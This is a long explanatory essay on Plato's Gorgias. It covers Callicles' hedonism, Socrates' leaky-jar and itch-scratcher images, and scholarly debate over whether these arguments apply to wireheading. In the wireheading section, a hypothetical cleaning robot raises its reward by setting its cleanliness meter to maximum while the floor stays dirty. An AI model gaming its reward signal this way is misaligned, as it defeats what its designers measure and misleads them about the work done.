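# Plato's leaky jars and itch-scratcher as arguments against wireheading

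## Callicles' hedonism and the modern idea of wireheading

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from around 380 BC, Socrates argues about rhetoric, justice and the best way to live. One of his opponents, an Athenian named Callicles, holds that happiness is having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates answers with two images of leaky jars, which nobody can keep full, and with a man who spends his life scratching an itch. These may remind modern readers of wireheading, the direct stimulation of reward, in which a person or a machine gets the signal that ordinarily accompanies success without the success. Plato was arguing about human lives, so applying his images to electrodes or software takes further argument.

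### The dialogue and its speakers

Socrates and his friend Chaerephon arrive just too late for a display by Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking who is staying with Callicles. Socrates asks Gorgias what his art is. Gorgias replies that it is the power to persuade juries, councils and assemblies, and that whoever has it will have the doctor and the trainer as slaves.

Three conversations follow, each franker than the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, Gorgias contradicts himself over whether he teaches his pupils justice. His pupil Polus drops that pretence and says that injustice is more advantageous than justice, though justice may be more admirable. Socrates shows that Polus is inconsistent too. Callicles then breaks in, saying that shame made the other two give way and that he will not be ashamed. He claims that the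 weak majority invented ordinary justice to hold exceptional men down. He argues from the behaviour of animals and from wars between states that, by nature, the superior should rule the inferior and have more than they do. Historians know nothing about Callicles from outside the dialogue, and Plato may have made him up.

Socrates asks what the better men should have more of, and whether the best weaver should get the biggest coat and the shoemaker the largest shoes. Callicles, disgusted, says that he means men of wisdom and courage in public affairs. Socrates then asks whether these men will also rule themselves, meaning whether they will be temperate and master their own pleasures and desires.

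The turn from justice to appetite is abrupt. Clifford Roberts offers an explanation in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*. Callicles understands doing injustice as getting more than one's fair share, and a man gets more than his share when he lets his appetites grow and then feeds them. His praise of injustice therefore rests on his praise of intemperance, so Socrates attacks the praise of intemperance. Socrates puts the stakes more simply when he begs Callicles not to let up, so that it may become clear how one ought to live.

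### What Callicles claims

Callicles begins his speech (491e–492c) by claiming that nobody who is a slave to anyone can be happy. He sees self-control as another kind of slavery, so he concludes that a man who would live rightly must let his desires become as strong as possible and not "chasten" them, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation.

Callicles thinks large desires are no use to someone who cannot satisfy them. The superior man therefore needs the virtues of courage and intelligence to serve his desires when they are at their height and to give each appetite what it wants. Most people lack this ability. Out of shame at their own weakness, he says, they call indulgence disgraceful and praise temperance. They give up nothing by doing so, because they could not have had the pleasures anyway.

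His test case is a man with no such excuse, a king's son or someone able to make himself a tyrant, who can enjoy good things with nobody in his way. Callicles thinks nothing could be worse for this man than temperance, which would make the law and the talk of the crowd his master. He concludes that luxury, licence and liberty, when backed by force, are virtue and happiness.

Socrates checks that he has understood Callicles, then infers from this view that people are wrong to say that those who want nothing are happy. Callicles agrees, because otherwise stones and corpses would be extremely happy.

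Callicles' retort refutes the popular saying that those who want nothing are happy. If wanting nothing were enough for happiness, a stone would be happy, and it is not. But the retort does not refute the more modest view that a happy person's wants are limited and within reach. That view is closer to what Socrates goes on to recommend, an orderly life in which a person is content with what he has. Callicles later uses the stone again, against the man whose jars are full, and Socrates has a harder time answering him there.

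### Happiness and hedonism

"Happiness" translates the Greek *eudaimonia*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy glosses as successful living. It describes a life that goes well as a whole, not just a good mood or a pleasant afternoon. In English, one can call a contented drunk happy and mean only that he feels fine, but in this debate calling him happy would be a much stronger claim. Moving from "his life is pleasant" to "his life is happy" therefore requires an argument, and Socrates asks Callicles about the two separately when he introduces the man with the itch.

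Hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, supplies the missing step. If it is true, the most pleasant life is also the best one, and the only remaining question is how to get it.

It is less certain that Callicles is a hedonist than his reputation suggests. He says that the pleasant and the good are the same only when Socrates presses him, and he says it to avoid contradicting himself (495a). Socrates immediately suspects him of saying something he doesn't believe. A few pages later, after losing two arguments, Callicles says that of course some pleasures are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the natural conclusion that he adopts hedonism to reject temperance, not the other way round. Roberts points out that Callicles never gives up intemperance, even after he abandons hedonism.

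Other scholars attribute a different motive to Callicles. Angela Hobbs (2009), in *Why should I be good?*, treats him as a case of misdirected *thumos*, the spirited part of the soul that loves competition and victory, though he at first seems to speak for appetite. Parry thinks he wants both enormous pleasure and honour in his life as a whole, and cannot have both. Such readings have much to support them, since Callicles admires command and daring, and it is hard to picture him envying a man who lay still and felt wonderful.

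Still, hedonism is the thesis he agrees to defend, and the one Socrates sets out to refute.

### Which hedonism?

George Rudebusch, in *O Hedonismo de Cálicles* (1999), the Portuguese translation of a 1992 article, distinguishes four possible readings of Callicles' hedonism. In all four, Callicles thinks that a person has reason to do only what serves his own interest, and that his life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure. The readings differ over which pleasures count and how a person should pursue them.

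On the prudential reading, Callicles wants the most pleasure over a whole lifetime, and will give up some now to have more later. This makes him a respectable philosopher and explains why he needs intelligence. Rudebusch rejects this reading because both of Socrates' formal arguments would then fail in an obvious way. One argument is that good and bad exclude each other, as health excludes disease, whereas the pleasure of drinking needs the pain of thirst and stops when the thirst stops. A prudential hedonist can accept this, because he thinks the good is getting the most pleasure over a lifetime, not each drink, and getting the most pleasure does exclude failing to get it. Socrates' other argument is that cowards sometimes enjoy themselves as much as brave men, for instance when the enemy retreats. The prudential hedonist can accept that too, so long as the brave get more pleasure over a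 lifetime.

On the indiscriminate reading, which Rudebusch finds in the scholars Terence Irwin and Charles Kahn, Callicles would satisfy every appetite he has. Rudebusch objects that this makes Callicles too easy to refute. Appetites conflict, so nobody could satisfy them all, and an audience that saw this might still admire tyrants and orators. The University of Vermont's course notes *Plato's Gorgias* say that such a life would suit a dog with attention deficit disorder.

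A third reading, the sybaritic one proposed by Justin Gosling and C. C. W. Taylor, limits Callicles' hedonism to short-term bodily pleasures. The text counts against this. Callicles agrees with Socrates that the soul has pleasures as well as the body (501b–c), though he agrees to little else by that stage, and the appetites that come up in the conversation include a city's appetite for ships and dockyards. He uses food and drink as models of desire but doesn't restrict desire to them.

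Rudebusch's own candidate is satisfaction hedonism of felt desire with respect to the intrinsically desirable. On this reading, the good is the satisfaction of the desires one feels for things wanted for their own sake, and any tyrant knows which desires he feels. Socrates had beaten Polus with an argument about means and ends. Suppose a tyrant wants a man dead because the man seems a threat, when in fact the tyrant's own survival depends on him. The tyrant feels a desire for that death but does not truly want it, since he wants it only as a means to safety. This argument does not work against Callicles' appetites, because they aim at things for their own sake. A thirsty man does not want the drink as a means to something else, so there is no further goal for him to be mistaken about.

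The reading also explains why Callicles wants desires to grow, not just be met. He would think someone had wasted the day if they snacked every half hour all afternoon, satisfying each desire as it came, and then had no appetite for dinner.

This reading may not differ much from the indiscriminate one. A 2000 review of Rudebusch's later book, *Socrates, Pleasure, and Value*, in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* argues that the two belong together, so that Callicles recommends satisfying every felt desire. The reviewer also answers the worry about tyrants. For Callicles, the whole point of being a tyrant is to be able to satisfy all one's desires, so an argument against that aim is also an argument against the tyrant's life. Callicles' speech supports the reviewer, since he talks of satisfying each appetite in turn and never mentions passing one over.

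Kristian Urstad objects to the whole traditional picture of Callicles as someone who lives for physical pleasure and sees no value in any restraint. He argues that this picture makes Callicles a straw man, and that Plato would not have gone to such trouble over an opponent only to give Socrates an easy win. Urstad thinks that Callicles' position fits no single label and that Socrates never quite addresses its central point. In *Freedom and Happiness in Socrates and Callicles*, he focuses on Callicles' idea of freedom and concludes that it can meet one of Socrates' two main objections but not the other.

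An argument that defeats one kind of hedonism can fail to affect another, as the argument from thirst fails to affect the prudential kind. If Urstad is right, Socrates might win every exchange and still not have answered the strongest case for the life that Callicles admires. Anyone who uses the jars and the itch against a modern form of hedonism therefore has to ask which kind it is.

### Wireheading

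The word "wireheading" has two senses. In the older one, it means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, for instance through an implanted electrode. This produces pleasure without the meal, friendship or victory that would ordinarily cause it. Experimenters have tried such stimulation on animals and people. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar case, an experience machine that gives its user any experience he chooses, though none of it is real.

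By extension, people who work on artificial intelligence use "wireheading" for an artificial agent taking control of its own reward signal. The reward signal is a number that training pushes a learning system to increase, and its designers mean it to measure something they care about. Suppose they reward a cleaning robot according to a meter that registers how clean the floor is. If the robot finds a way to set the meter to its maximum, its reward goes up while the floor stays dirty. The robot doesn't have to feel anything for this to happen. This is an important difference from the first sense, because Callicles and Socrates are arguing about pleasures that somebody enjoys.

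A further distinction in Rudebusch makes it doubtful that Callicles would approve of wireheading. Stimulation hedonism takes pleasure to be a particular kind of sensation; in its crudest form, it identifies pleasure with the stimulation of certain fibres in the nerves or the brain. Satisfaction hedonism takes pleasure to be the satisfying of desire. A person with an electrode and a steady current has exactly what the stimulation hedonist calls good. But Callicles is a satisfaction hedonist, since he says that a man who has had his fill can have no more pleasure, which implies that pleasure requires a desire as well as its satisfaction.

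Rudebusch thinks that Callicles has the better theory here, partly because of what people report after taking certain drugs. They say that a pain feels the same as before but that they no longer mind it. If that is so, the sensation alone cannot be what made it painful, and the same should hold for pleasure. A brain electrode that produced a sensation nobody wanted would then produce no pleasure.

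But a wire might also satisfy a strong desire for the next pulse, or give its user the feeling of satisfaction while his other desires went unmet. The second would content Callicles only if he values feeling satisfied rather than actually getting what he wants. Rudebusch leans towards the view that Callicles values the feeling, though he admits that little in the dialogue requires that reading. If Rudebusch is right, Callicles has no principled ground for refusing the wire, however little it resembles the life of a tyrant.

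Whether Socrates' argument against Callicles also applies to wireheading depends on what he finds wrong with Callicles' life. If the fault is counting whatever is pleasant as good, the wirehead shares it. If it is the labour of feeding a desire that always comes back, a current that never stopped might seem to remove the problem.

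## The leaky jars and insatiable desire

Socrates tells two stories that use leaking jars to describe the work of trying to satisfy desire. They appear within a page of each other, but their differences matter to the argument.

### The sieve in Hades

Callicles has just dismissed contentment as fit only for stones and corpses. Socrates replies by quoting Euripides, who wondered whether the living might be dead, and then retells a fable that he says he heard from a wise man and attributes to some Sicilian or Italian. The fable depends on puns. The body (*sōma*) is our tomb (*sēma*). The part of the soul where the desires are is easily persuaded (*pithanon*), so the storyteller named it a jar (*pithos*). Thoughtless people (*anoētoi*) are the uninitiated (*amyētoi*), and their jar leaks because nothing satisfies it. They are the most wretched of the dead in Hades, where they carry water to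 the leaking jar in a sieve. The sieve is their soul, which holds nothing because it is unreliable and forgetful.

The jar and the sieve both leak. The jar stands for the appetites, which never stay full, and the sieve stands for the soul that tries to fill them. The pun on "persuadable" fits Damien Storey's argument in *Mere Appearances* that appetites in the *Gorgias* arise when a person accepts without question how food, drink or sex appears to him.

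The fable also turns Callicles' joke about corpses against him, because it shows the insatiable man already toiling among the dead. Katharine O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, points out that Greeks often described the ascetic's life as a living death. In Aristophanes' *Clouds*, a man about to join Socrates' school fears it will leave him half dead.

Socrates admits that all this borders on the absurd. He asks Callicles whether he is persuaded, or whether no number of such fables would change his mind. Callicles says the second is closer to the truth.

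### Why Socrates changes the image

Socrates then offers a comparison "from the same school". Two men each have jars for wine, honey, milk and other things, all from sources that are scarce and hard to reach. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he stops and gives them no more thought. The other man can get the same supplies with the same difficulty, but his jars are leaky and rotten, so he has to fill them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Socrates asks which man is happier.

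O'Reilly thinks Socrates changes the image on purpose. Socrates drops the sieve, the water and the underworld, and no longer calls anyone thoughtless. The two men want the same things and are equally able to get them, so they differ only in their jars. The new version can also easily be read as the same story retold. Eva Keuls, in a study of the water-carrier myth, thought the sieve was an incongruous duplication of the leaking jar, and E. R. Dodds, in his commentary, thought Socrates was picking out the one detail he needed.

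Her explanation starts from Callicles' superior man, who is supposed to be able to satisfy his appetites, which a man carrying water in a sieve cannot do. Callicles doesn't mind water running out of the jar, but he would mind if it never got there. Socrates also has not shown that insatiable desires make people stupid, so Callicles can say that the fable doesn't describe his superior man. In the comparison of the two men, Socrates drops the charge of mindlessness and forgetfulness, so his argument also applies to a stronger hedonist, one who plans well and gets what he wants.

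O'Reilly considers another explanation, that Callicles objects to dividing the soul into parts, and rejects it. Callicles talks easily about people who set up a master over themselves, and he thinks they are foolish, not impossible. She also concedes that his one-line answer to the fable reveals little about his reasons, so her case rests on what Socrates alters. That seems enough, because an intelligent pleasure-seeker could have rejected the sieve as a picture of himself more easily than the jar, whether or not Callicles noticed.

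Socrates has some grounds for the charge he drops. Later (501a) he compares the pursuit of pleasure to cookery, which works from habit and a memory of what usually happens, without knowing why. O'Reilly uses this passage to explain why the sieve in the fable is the soul while the jar is only a part of it. She compares the soul that serves its own appetites to a sick doctor treating himself. On her reading, serving insatiable appetites damages the judgement needed to serve them. This may well be true of some people, but Socrates would need evidence about what indulgence does to the mind, and he offers hardly any.

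### The argument from the two men

The comparison amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Wine, honey and the rest are scarce, and getting them takes hard toil.
2. A man whose jars are sound fills them and is then at ease.
3. A man whose jars leak has to go on filling them day and night.
4. If he stops, he suffers extreme distress.
5. A life of ease with full jars is happier than a life of endless toil under the threat of distress.

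Socrates concludes that the temperate man is happier than the intemperate one. He describes the two lives and hopes that Callicles will see for himself that premise 5 is true, but he never asserts it outright.

Premise 2 is false if taken literally, because a temperate man who eats a good lunch is hungry again by evening. Every jar leaks, so the contrast is between slow leaks and fast ones. This barely weakens Socrates' argument, because a jar that leaks slowly needs little refilling. But he needs a reason to think the intemperate man's jars leak faster, and Callicles has given him one by recommending that desires grow as large as possible.

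Premise 1 is more doubtful for the man Callicles has in mind, a tyrant who can send other people to fetch the honey. Socrates doesn't deal with this in the *Gorgias*, but in Book IX of the *Republic* he says that the tyrant's soul is always needy and suffers from unfulfilled desire. Paul Shorey's note on the line refers the reader back to the jars. Power makes each jug easier to get, but if satisfying desires makes them grow, they may exceed even a tyrant's supply. A few pages later in the *Republic*, Socrates again describes people who chase bodily pleasure as trying to fill a vessel full of holes.

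Premise 4 raises a different problem for Callicles. He had said that nobody who is a slave to anyone can be happy, and the man with leaky jars has to keep working whether he likes it or not. Callicles could answer that a man who serves his own desires has no master, but this man didn't choose the distress that drives him and can't get rid of it.

### Callicles' reply and the plover

Callicles rejects premise 5. He says that a man who has had his fill no longer feels joy or pain and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life consists in having as much as possible flow in.

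Socrates asks whether a large inflow requires a large outflow, and therefore large holes. Callicles says it certainly does. Socrates replies that the life Callicles describes is then that of a plover, not of a corpse or a stone. W. R. M. Lamb explains in a note that this bird habitually drank water and then ejected it.

The most anyone can pour into a jar is what it holds plus what leaks out, so a man who wants to pour without limit must also want the jar to leak without limit. Callicles therefore has to welcome hunger for the sake of eating and thirst for the sake of drinking, rather than treat them as bad luck that comes with his pleasures. When Socrates asks whether he means this, he says yes.

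The plover comparison does not refute Callicles. He can accept the bird's life as readily as he accepts the leaky jars, and anyone who has looked forward to dinner all day will see his point. But if he finds the bird contemptible, he is judging its life by something other than how much pleasure it contains.

### A numerical illustration

Callicles and Socrates are counting different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose two men each have an empty jar that holds 10 units. One jar is sound, so its owner pours in only 10 units. The other leaks 2 units an hour, and its owner keeps it full for 24 hours, so he pours in 10 units to fill it and 48 to replace what leaks out. Once full, both jars stay at 10 units.

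Suppose also that each unit gives 1 unit of pleasure as it goes in and requires some amount of toil, *c*. The man with the sound jar ends with 10(1 − *c*), and the man with the leaky jar ends with 58(1 − *c*).

| Measure | Sound jar | Leaky jar |
|---|---|---|
| Total inflow | 10 | 58 |
| Level held | 10 | 10 |
| Pleasure minus toil, at 0.5 a unit | 5 | 29 |
| Pleasure minus toil, at 1 a unit | 0 | 0 |
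| Pleasure minus toil, at 1.5 a unit | −5 | −29 |

If pleasure is measured by inflow, the man with leaky jars is better off than the man with sound ones as long as the pleasure of each unit poured outweighs the toil. They are equally well off when the two balance, and the leaky man is worse off when the toil is greater. But in that last case pouring brings both men more toil than pleasure, and neither had any reason to start except to escape distress. So if every unit takes the same toil, toil counts against Callicles only when it counts against drinking at all.

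Socrates has a better case if the liquid is scarce. Suppose each of the first 10 units takes 0.5 units of effort to get, and each of the other 48, which come from springs that are drying up, takes 1.5. The man with the sound jar ends with 5, and the man with the leaky jar ends with −19. Moderate drinking is now worth the effort and endless drinking is not, which is what Socrates wanted to show.

The result changes again if the pleasure comes from having a full jar. Both men then enjoy the same level of pleasure, but one has to pour in 48 extra units, so he is worse off if pouring takes any toil at all. Callicles and Socrates could therefore agree on every fact about the two men and still disagree about who is happier. The argument also depends on how much toil the filling takes, which makes effortless stimulation a difficult case for it.

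### Is pleasure the filling of a lack?

Callicles' way of counting assumes the replenishment model, on which pleasure is the filling of a lack, such as drinking when thirsty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Socrates, not Callicles, develops this model, so it is hard to know how firmly Callicles holds it. But Callicles needs something like it to claim that a full man can have no pleasure.

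The illustration left out the pain that this model involves. Scholars usually take Plato to mean that pain accompanies the emptying and pleasure the refilling. In *Plato on Pleasures Mixed with Pains*, Mehmet Erginel (2019) argues that for Plato pain depends on being in a state of lack, whether that lack is growing or shrinking. On this view, thirst can keep hurting while one drinks. If Erginel is right, a man who lets his jar run low in order to enjoy a long drink may be in pain both while it empties and while it refills.

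Plato later described pleasures that do not fit the pattern of thirst. In Book IX of the *Republic* (584b), Socrates gives the example of the pleasures of smell, which can be very great, come suddenly without any pain beforehand, and leave none behind. The *Philebus* (51b) adds beautiful colours, shapes and sounds, and contrasts these pure pleasures with pleasures mixed with pain, like scratching. It also includes learning, an example James Warren (2010) discusses. Forgetting something does not hurt in itself, although a person may be upset later when he needs what he has forgotten.

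These examples suggest the best answer to Callicles' remark about the stone, though Socrates never gives it in the *Gorgias*. A man whose jars are all full has stopped wanting honey, but he can still enjoy smelling a rose or learning some geometry.

Pure pleasures refute Callicles' claim that pleasure must follow a felt want, but they do not overturn the whole model. According to the *Philebus*, they still fill a lack, though we feel only the filling. Plato also makes a bolder claim in the *Philebus* (53b–c), that any pure pleasure, however small, is pleasanter than a great impure one. Callicles would surely reject this, since a drink after a day in the sun seems far more intense than a passing smell. Plato has to show that purity makes a pleasure more pleasant, as well as more respectable.

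Aristotle attacks the model more directly in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argues that if pleasure were replenishment, whatever is replenished would feel the pleasure. That would be the body, but people do not think the body is what feels pleasure. So replenishment is not pleasure, although a person may feel pleasure during it, just as he may feel pain during surgery. Aristotle thinks philosophers got the theory from food, where hunger comes before the pleasure of eating. But the pleasures of learning, smells, many sights and sounds, memories and hopes need no earlier pain, and he asks what lack they could be filling.

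Plato's idea of unfelt lacks might explain the pleasure of learning, since ignorance is a kind of lack. It seems less convincing for the pleasure of remembering, because it is hard to say what a man lacked before he happened to remember a good holiday.

*Aristotle on pleasure and energeia* (2020) explains Aristotle's account of drinking. The body takes in water through a nutritive process that nobody is conscious of. The pleasure is a conscious activity that occurs at the same time in another part of the animal. If so, the 58 units in the illustration measure water, not enjoyment. The man with the leaky jar may still enjoy himself more, but Callicles can't prove it by pointing to how much the man has poured.

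In *Varieties of Pleasure in Plato and Aristotle*, A. W. Price (2017) calls it tempting to suggest that Plato and Aristotle may each be right about different pleasures. The jars would then be a good model of the pleasures of thirst but not of those of geometry. Callicles could still rank the pleasures of thirst higher, but he would have to argue for that ranking, because it would no longer follow from what pleasure is.

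### Epicurus and the full jar

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens a few decades after Plato's death, was a hedonist who preferred the full jar. He taught that freedom from pain and want is itself the greatest pleasure, and that once a person has it, delicacies can vary his pleasure but not increase it. Epicureans called this freedom katastematic pleasure and distinguished it from kinetic pleasure, which involves movement or change. On the usual interpretation, drinking while thirsty is a kinetic pleasure, and no longer being thirsty is a katastematic one.

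This reverses the argument about the two men. Callicles assumed that a hedonist must choose the leaky jars, because a man whose jars are full has no pleasure left to feel. For Epicurus, the man with full jars has as much pleasure as anyone can have, and the man with leaky jars works day and night for something he could have had by repairing them. Epicurus also denied that the sources for filling the jars are scarce, as long as one wants the right things. He held that our natural needs are few and easy to meet, and that limitless desires come from false opinions about what we need. In *The Leaky Cask Hypothetical*, a post on an Epicurean forum, Cassius Amicus asks whether Callicles should have said that pleasure is the absence of pain and left his casks empty. An Epicurean wouldn't need to leave them empty, because he could fill them with things as easy to get as bread and water.

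The difficulty is whether the absence of want is a pleasure. Torquatus, the Epicurean spokesman in the Roman writer Cicero's work, argues that it is, and David Wolfsdorf examines his argument in *Pleasure in Ancient Greek Philosophy* (2013). Torquatus reasons that when pain leaves us we rejoice in being free of it, that whatever we rejoice in is a pleasure, and that freedom from pain is therefore a pleasure. But someone may rejoice at being released from pain and feel nothing an hour later, though still free of it. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, compared the Epicurean ideal to the condition of a man asleep, which is close to what Callicles said about the stone.

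Plato would have sided with the Cyrenaics on this. In the *Philebus* (44a), Socrates says that people who think they feel pleasure whenever they are not in pain have a false opinion. According to the *Republic*, there is a calm state between pleasure and pain, and people who reach it from pain mistake it for pleasure, much as someone who had never seen white might mistake grey for white when comparing it with black. Derek van Zoonen (2025), in *Deceptive Pleasure in Plato's Republic*, takes Plato to mean that a real pleasure requires both a pleasant feeling and a physical or psychological need that is being met. On this reading, a man whose jars are full and who isn't learning or smelling anything is meeting no need, so he is calm and only seems to be enjoying himself.

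Socrates can therefore accept Callicles' point that fullness is not a pleasure. He asked which man is happier, and he can answer that the full man is, even though he has no more pleasure. Epicurus cannot say this, since for him a happy life is a pleasant one. Epicurus' best reply to Plato is that the sick man who longs for health is the wrong example. A contented person still enjoys his freedom from want long after any contrast with pain has faded, and he enjoys it while he is awake, talking to his friends and thinking.

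Epicurus's followers accepted the image itself. The Roman poet Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into verse, also used the water-carriers of the underworld. In his poem, as O'Reilly notes, they are girls in the bloom of youth whose vessel never fills, and they represent people who feed an ungrateful mind with good things and never satisfy it.

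## The itch and the difference between pleasant and good

Callicles has just accepted the plover's life, in which a man keeps himself hungry so that he can go on eating. Socrates congratulates him and tells him not to be bashful. He then asks whether a man who has an itch and can scratch it as much as he likes would be happy if he spent his whole life scratching.

The man with leaky jars had to work day and night because wine and honey were scarce, but the scratcher needs only his fingernails. Socrates can't object that the scratcher has to toil for his pleasure, so anyone who thinks the scratcher lives badly must find something else wrong with his life.

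### From the scratcher to the catamite

Callicles complains that Socrates is odd and a stump-orator. Socrates replies that this is how he upset Polus and Gorgias, but that Callicles is too manly to mind. Callicles then says that the scratcher too will live pleasantly. When Socrates asks whether he will also live happily, Callicles says "certainly".

Socrates asks whether this holds only if the man wants to scratch his head, and how Callicles would answer if asked about everything that follows. The last case is the life of the *kinaidos*, which Lamb translates as "catamite". The Greek word was an insult for a man who took the passive role in sex with other men. Socrates calls such a life awful, shameful and wretched, and asks whether Callicles will dare to call these men happy if they get plenty of what they want.

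Callicles asks Socrates whether he isn't ashamed to lead the discussion to such things. Socrates replies that the person leading it there is the one who says that people who enjoy themselves are happy, whatever they enjoy.

The itch-scratcher and the *kinaidos* are more alike than they look. Luiz Eduardo Freitas (2018), in *A imagem do kinaidos no Górgias de Platão*, points out that when Socrates asks whether the man scratches only his head, he invites Callicles to think of itches elsewhere on the body. On this reading the *kinaidos*, like the scratcher, enjoys the act itself and isn't doing it for money.

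### What Callicles is ashamed of

The last example relies on Athenian ideas about sex that a modern reader need not share. The only reason Socrates gives for calling the life wretched is the shame attached to it.

Freitas reviews several explanations of that shame. Kenneth Dover, in his study of Greek homosexuality, held that Athenians thought no man could enjoy the passive role, and so assumed that anyone who took it was a prostitute. A man accused of prostitution risked severe punishment, even death, if he spoke in the Assembly. Charles Kahn concluded that Callicles, who wants a public career, cannot call such a life happy. Freitas objects that if the *kinaidos* feels no pleasure, as Dover's explanation implies, his life doesn't test hedonism. Callicles could also avoid Kahn's conclusion by making an exception for one sexual practice.

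John Winkler thought that Athenians saw the *kinaidos* as the opposite of the self-controlled citizen-soldier. A man might enjoy the life of a *kinaidos* if he cared only for pleasure, but it would be dishonourable. This reading allows that the life is pleasant, but Freitas doubts that it explains Callicles' reaction, because Callicles has already praised lack of self-control without shame and thinks manliness means having the courage to ignore convention.

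Daniel Lopes (2023), in *Callicles as a Potential Tyrant in Plato's Gorgias*, argues that the shame shows Callicles falling short of his own ideal, since the superior man was supposed to have the courage to overcome such feelings. Lopes also notes that Callicles first praised using courage and intelligence to satisfy large appetites. By the time Socrates mentions the itch, Callicles is praising the satisfaction of any desire, and scratching an itch requires neither courage nor intelligence.

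Callicles had earlier complained that Socrates beat Polus by shaming him. *Shame as a Tool for Persuasion in Plato's Gorgias* explains why this would be a serious fault. If shame makes people say things they don't believe, refuting them cannot improve them. Jessica Moss defends Socrates against the charge, though she grants that he uses shame here instead of reasoning. But Callicles says that the pleasant and the good are the same, to avoid contradicting himself, whereas Polus had retreated to a respectable opinion. Callicles' embarrassment is evidence that he doesn't fully believe his claim, but not that it is false.

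### The itch without the shame

Scratching one's head is not shameful, yet most people would pity a man who did nothing else for seventy years. Their reaction supports an argument that makes no use of the *kinaidos*:

1. If pleasure is the good, any life with enough pleasure in it is a happy life.
2. A life of scratching could have enough pleasure in it.
3. A life of scratching could not be a happy life.

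It follows that pleasure is not the good. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects a view because it leads to an unacceptable result. The reasoning is valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of the premises.

Callicles rejects the third, and he is consistent in doing so. A hedonist can add that people who pity the scratcher are imagining his life wrongly. They picture raw skin, boredom and an itch that never goes away, all of which are unpleasant. For his life to be pleasant overall, the scratcher must have enough pleasure to outweigh all of that every day, and few people have experienced such a life to judge it by.

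Later hedonists have disagreed about similar cases. John Stuart Mill ranked some pleasures above others and said that it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. Rod Jenks (2007) writes in *The Sounds of Silence* that Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures by factors such as intensity and duration, would presumably have preferred to be a very satisfied pig. Someone who accepts that preference has no reason to object to the itch-scratcher's life.

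The itch example therefore makes hedonism harder to accept, though it doesn't prove it false. Most people probably wouldn't envy the man even if his scratching were twice as pleasant, which suggests that they want something from life besides pleasure, such as friends, knowledge or work worth doing. The hedonist has to say that people want these things only for the pleasure they bring, or that they are mistaken to want them for any other reason.

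### Does Socrates refute hedonism or only Callicles?

In *Cross-Examining Socrates*, John Beversluis argues that Socrates cheats by manoeuvring people into positions they don't hold and then refuting those positions, according to a 2001 review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*. Once Callicles has renounced shame, he becomes "a sitting duck for every shameful thesis that comes along". Beversluis believes Callicles really thinks that the scratcher is unhappy and that the pleasant is different from the good.

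Jenks replies that Callicles would be a different character without unrestricted hedonism. He reports that most other commentators take the middle position that Socrates refutes Callicles but not hedonism. Callicles admires courage as well as pleasure, so Socrates can set one against the other. A hedonist who admired only pleasure would not have this problem.

Beversluis is probably right about what Callicles believes, because Callicles later says that everyone thinks some pleasures are better than others. But Socrates had given him a chance to qualify his view by asking whether there are pleasures that aren't good. When Socrates asked again whether he really held that enjoyment is the good, Callicles said he did.

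Socrates has two more arguments, and Jenks thinks the first of them defeats hedonism itself.

### Pleasure and pain at the same time

Socrates begins the first argument (495e–497d) with health. A man with the eye disease ophthalmia doesn't have healthy eyes at the same time, and when he recovers he doesn't lose both at once. Callicles agrees that faring well and faring badly are opposites of this kind. He also agrees that if a man can have two things at once and lose them both at once, they cannot be the good and the bad.

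Socrates then turns to thirst. Callicles grants that every want is painful and that drinking when thirsty is pleasant. The drinker therefore feels pleasure and pain together, and both stop when his thirst ends. So pleasure is not the same as faring well, nor is pain the same as faring badly. Callicles calls the questions petty, and Gorgias steps in to make him answer.

Beversluis doubts that the pleasure and the pain occur together, since an aspirin takes a while to relieve a headache. Jenks answers that a swim on a hot afternoon brings relief at once, and that Socrates needs only some cases in which pleasure and pain coincide. Plato seems to have kept thinking about the question. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates rubs his leg, which has just been unchained, and remarks that pleasure and pain do not come to a man at the same time, though whoever catches one nearly always gets the other.

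The answer also depends on what pain is. Scholars usually read Plato as saying that pain occurs only while a lack grows. On that reading, a thirsty man would stop hurting with his first gulp, and Socrates' premise would be false. His argument requires the reading that Erginel defends, on which pain can continue while the lack shrinks.

Terence Irwin attacks the other premise, that good and bad cannot occur together. He argues that a person can be well off in some ways and badly off in others. Jenks replies that Socrates only denies that good and bad can occur together in the same respect. A patient halfway through a course of antibiotics may feel better and still have an infection, but these are different respects. However, the hedonist can use the same reply about pleasure and pain. The drinker enjoys the water he is swallowing and suffers from the thirst that remains, and these look like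 different respects too.

A hedonist who counts the overall balance can answer more simply. He calls each pleasure a good thing and each pain a bad thing, but he says that a man fares well only when his pleasure exceeds his pain. If *p* is the pleasure and *n* the pain, the man fares well when *p* − *n* is above zero and badly when it is below zero. An invented example shows how this works for the drinker:

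| Stage | Pleasure (*p*) | Pain (*n*) | Balance (*p* − *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty, with nothing to drink | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| First gulps | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Nearly satisfied | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thirst gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows the man feels pleasure and pain together, but he has only one balance of the two at a time. He therefore never fares well and badly at once, and he never stops faring well at the same moment he stops faring badly. So the balance hedonist can accept everything Socrates observes about thirst.

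Jenks thinks the argument rules out this hedonist's view. If "good" and "bad" exclude each other while "pleasant" and "painful" do not, he says, then a better pleasure cannot just be a more pleasant one. But his reasoning depends on treating good and bad as moral qualities of actions. The hedonist is talking about what is good for a person, and has no reason to deny that the same person can have something good and something bad at once. Jenks raises the worry that the argument shows only how people use words. He replies that an aspiring orator like Callicles is in no position to dismiss words, but that does not answer other hedonists.

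The argument still weakens Callicles' advice. If each stage in the table lasts equally long, the episode adds up to zero, and the man would have been just as well off if he had never got thirsty. Callicles measured a pleasant life by how much flows in. Once he admits that every want is painful, he must also count the pain of the larger desires he recommends. Letting them grow makes sense only if the pleasure grows faster than the pain.

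### Cowards and brave men

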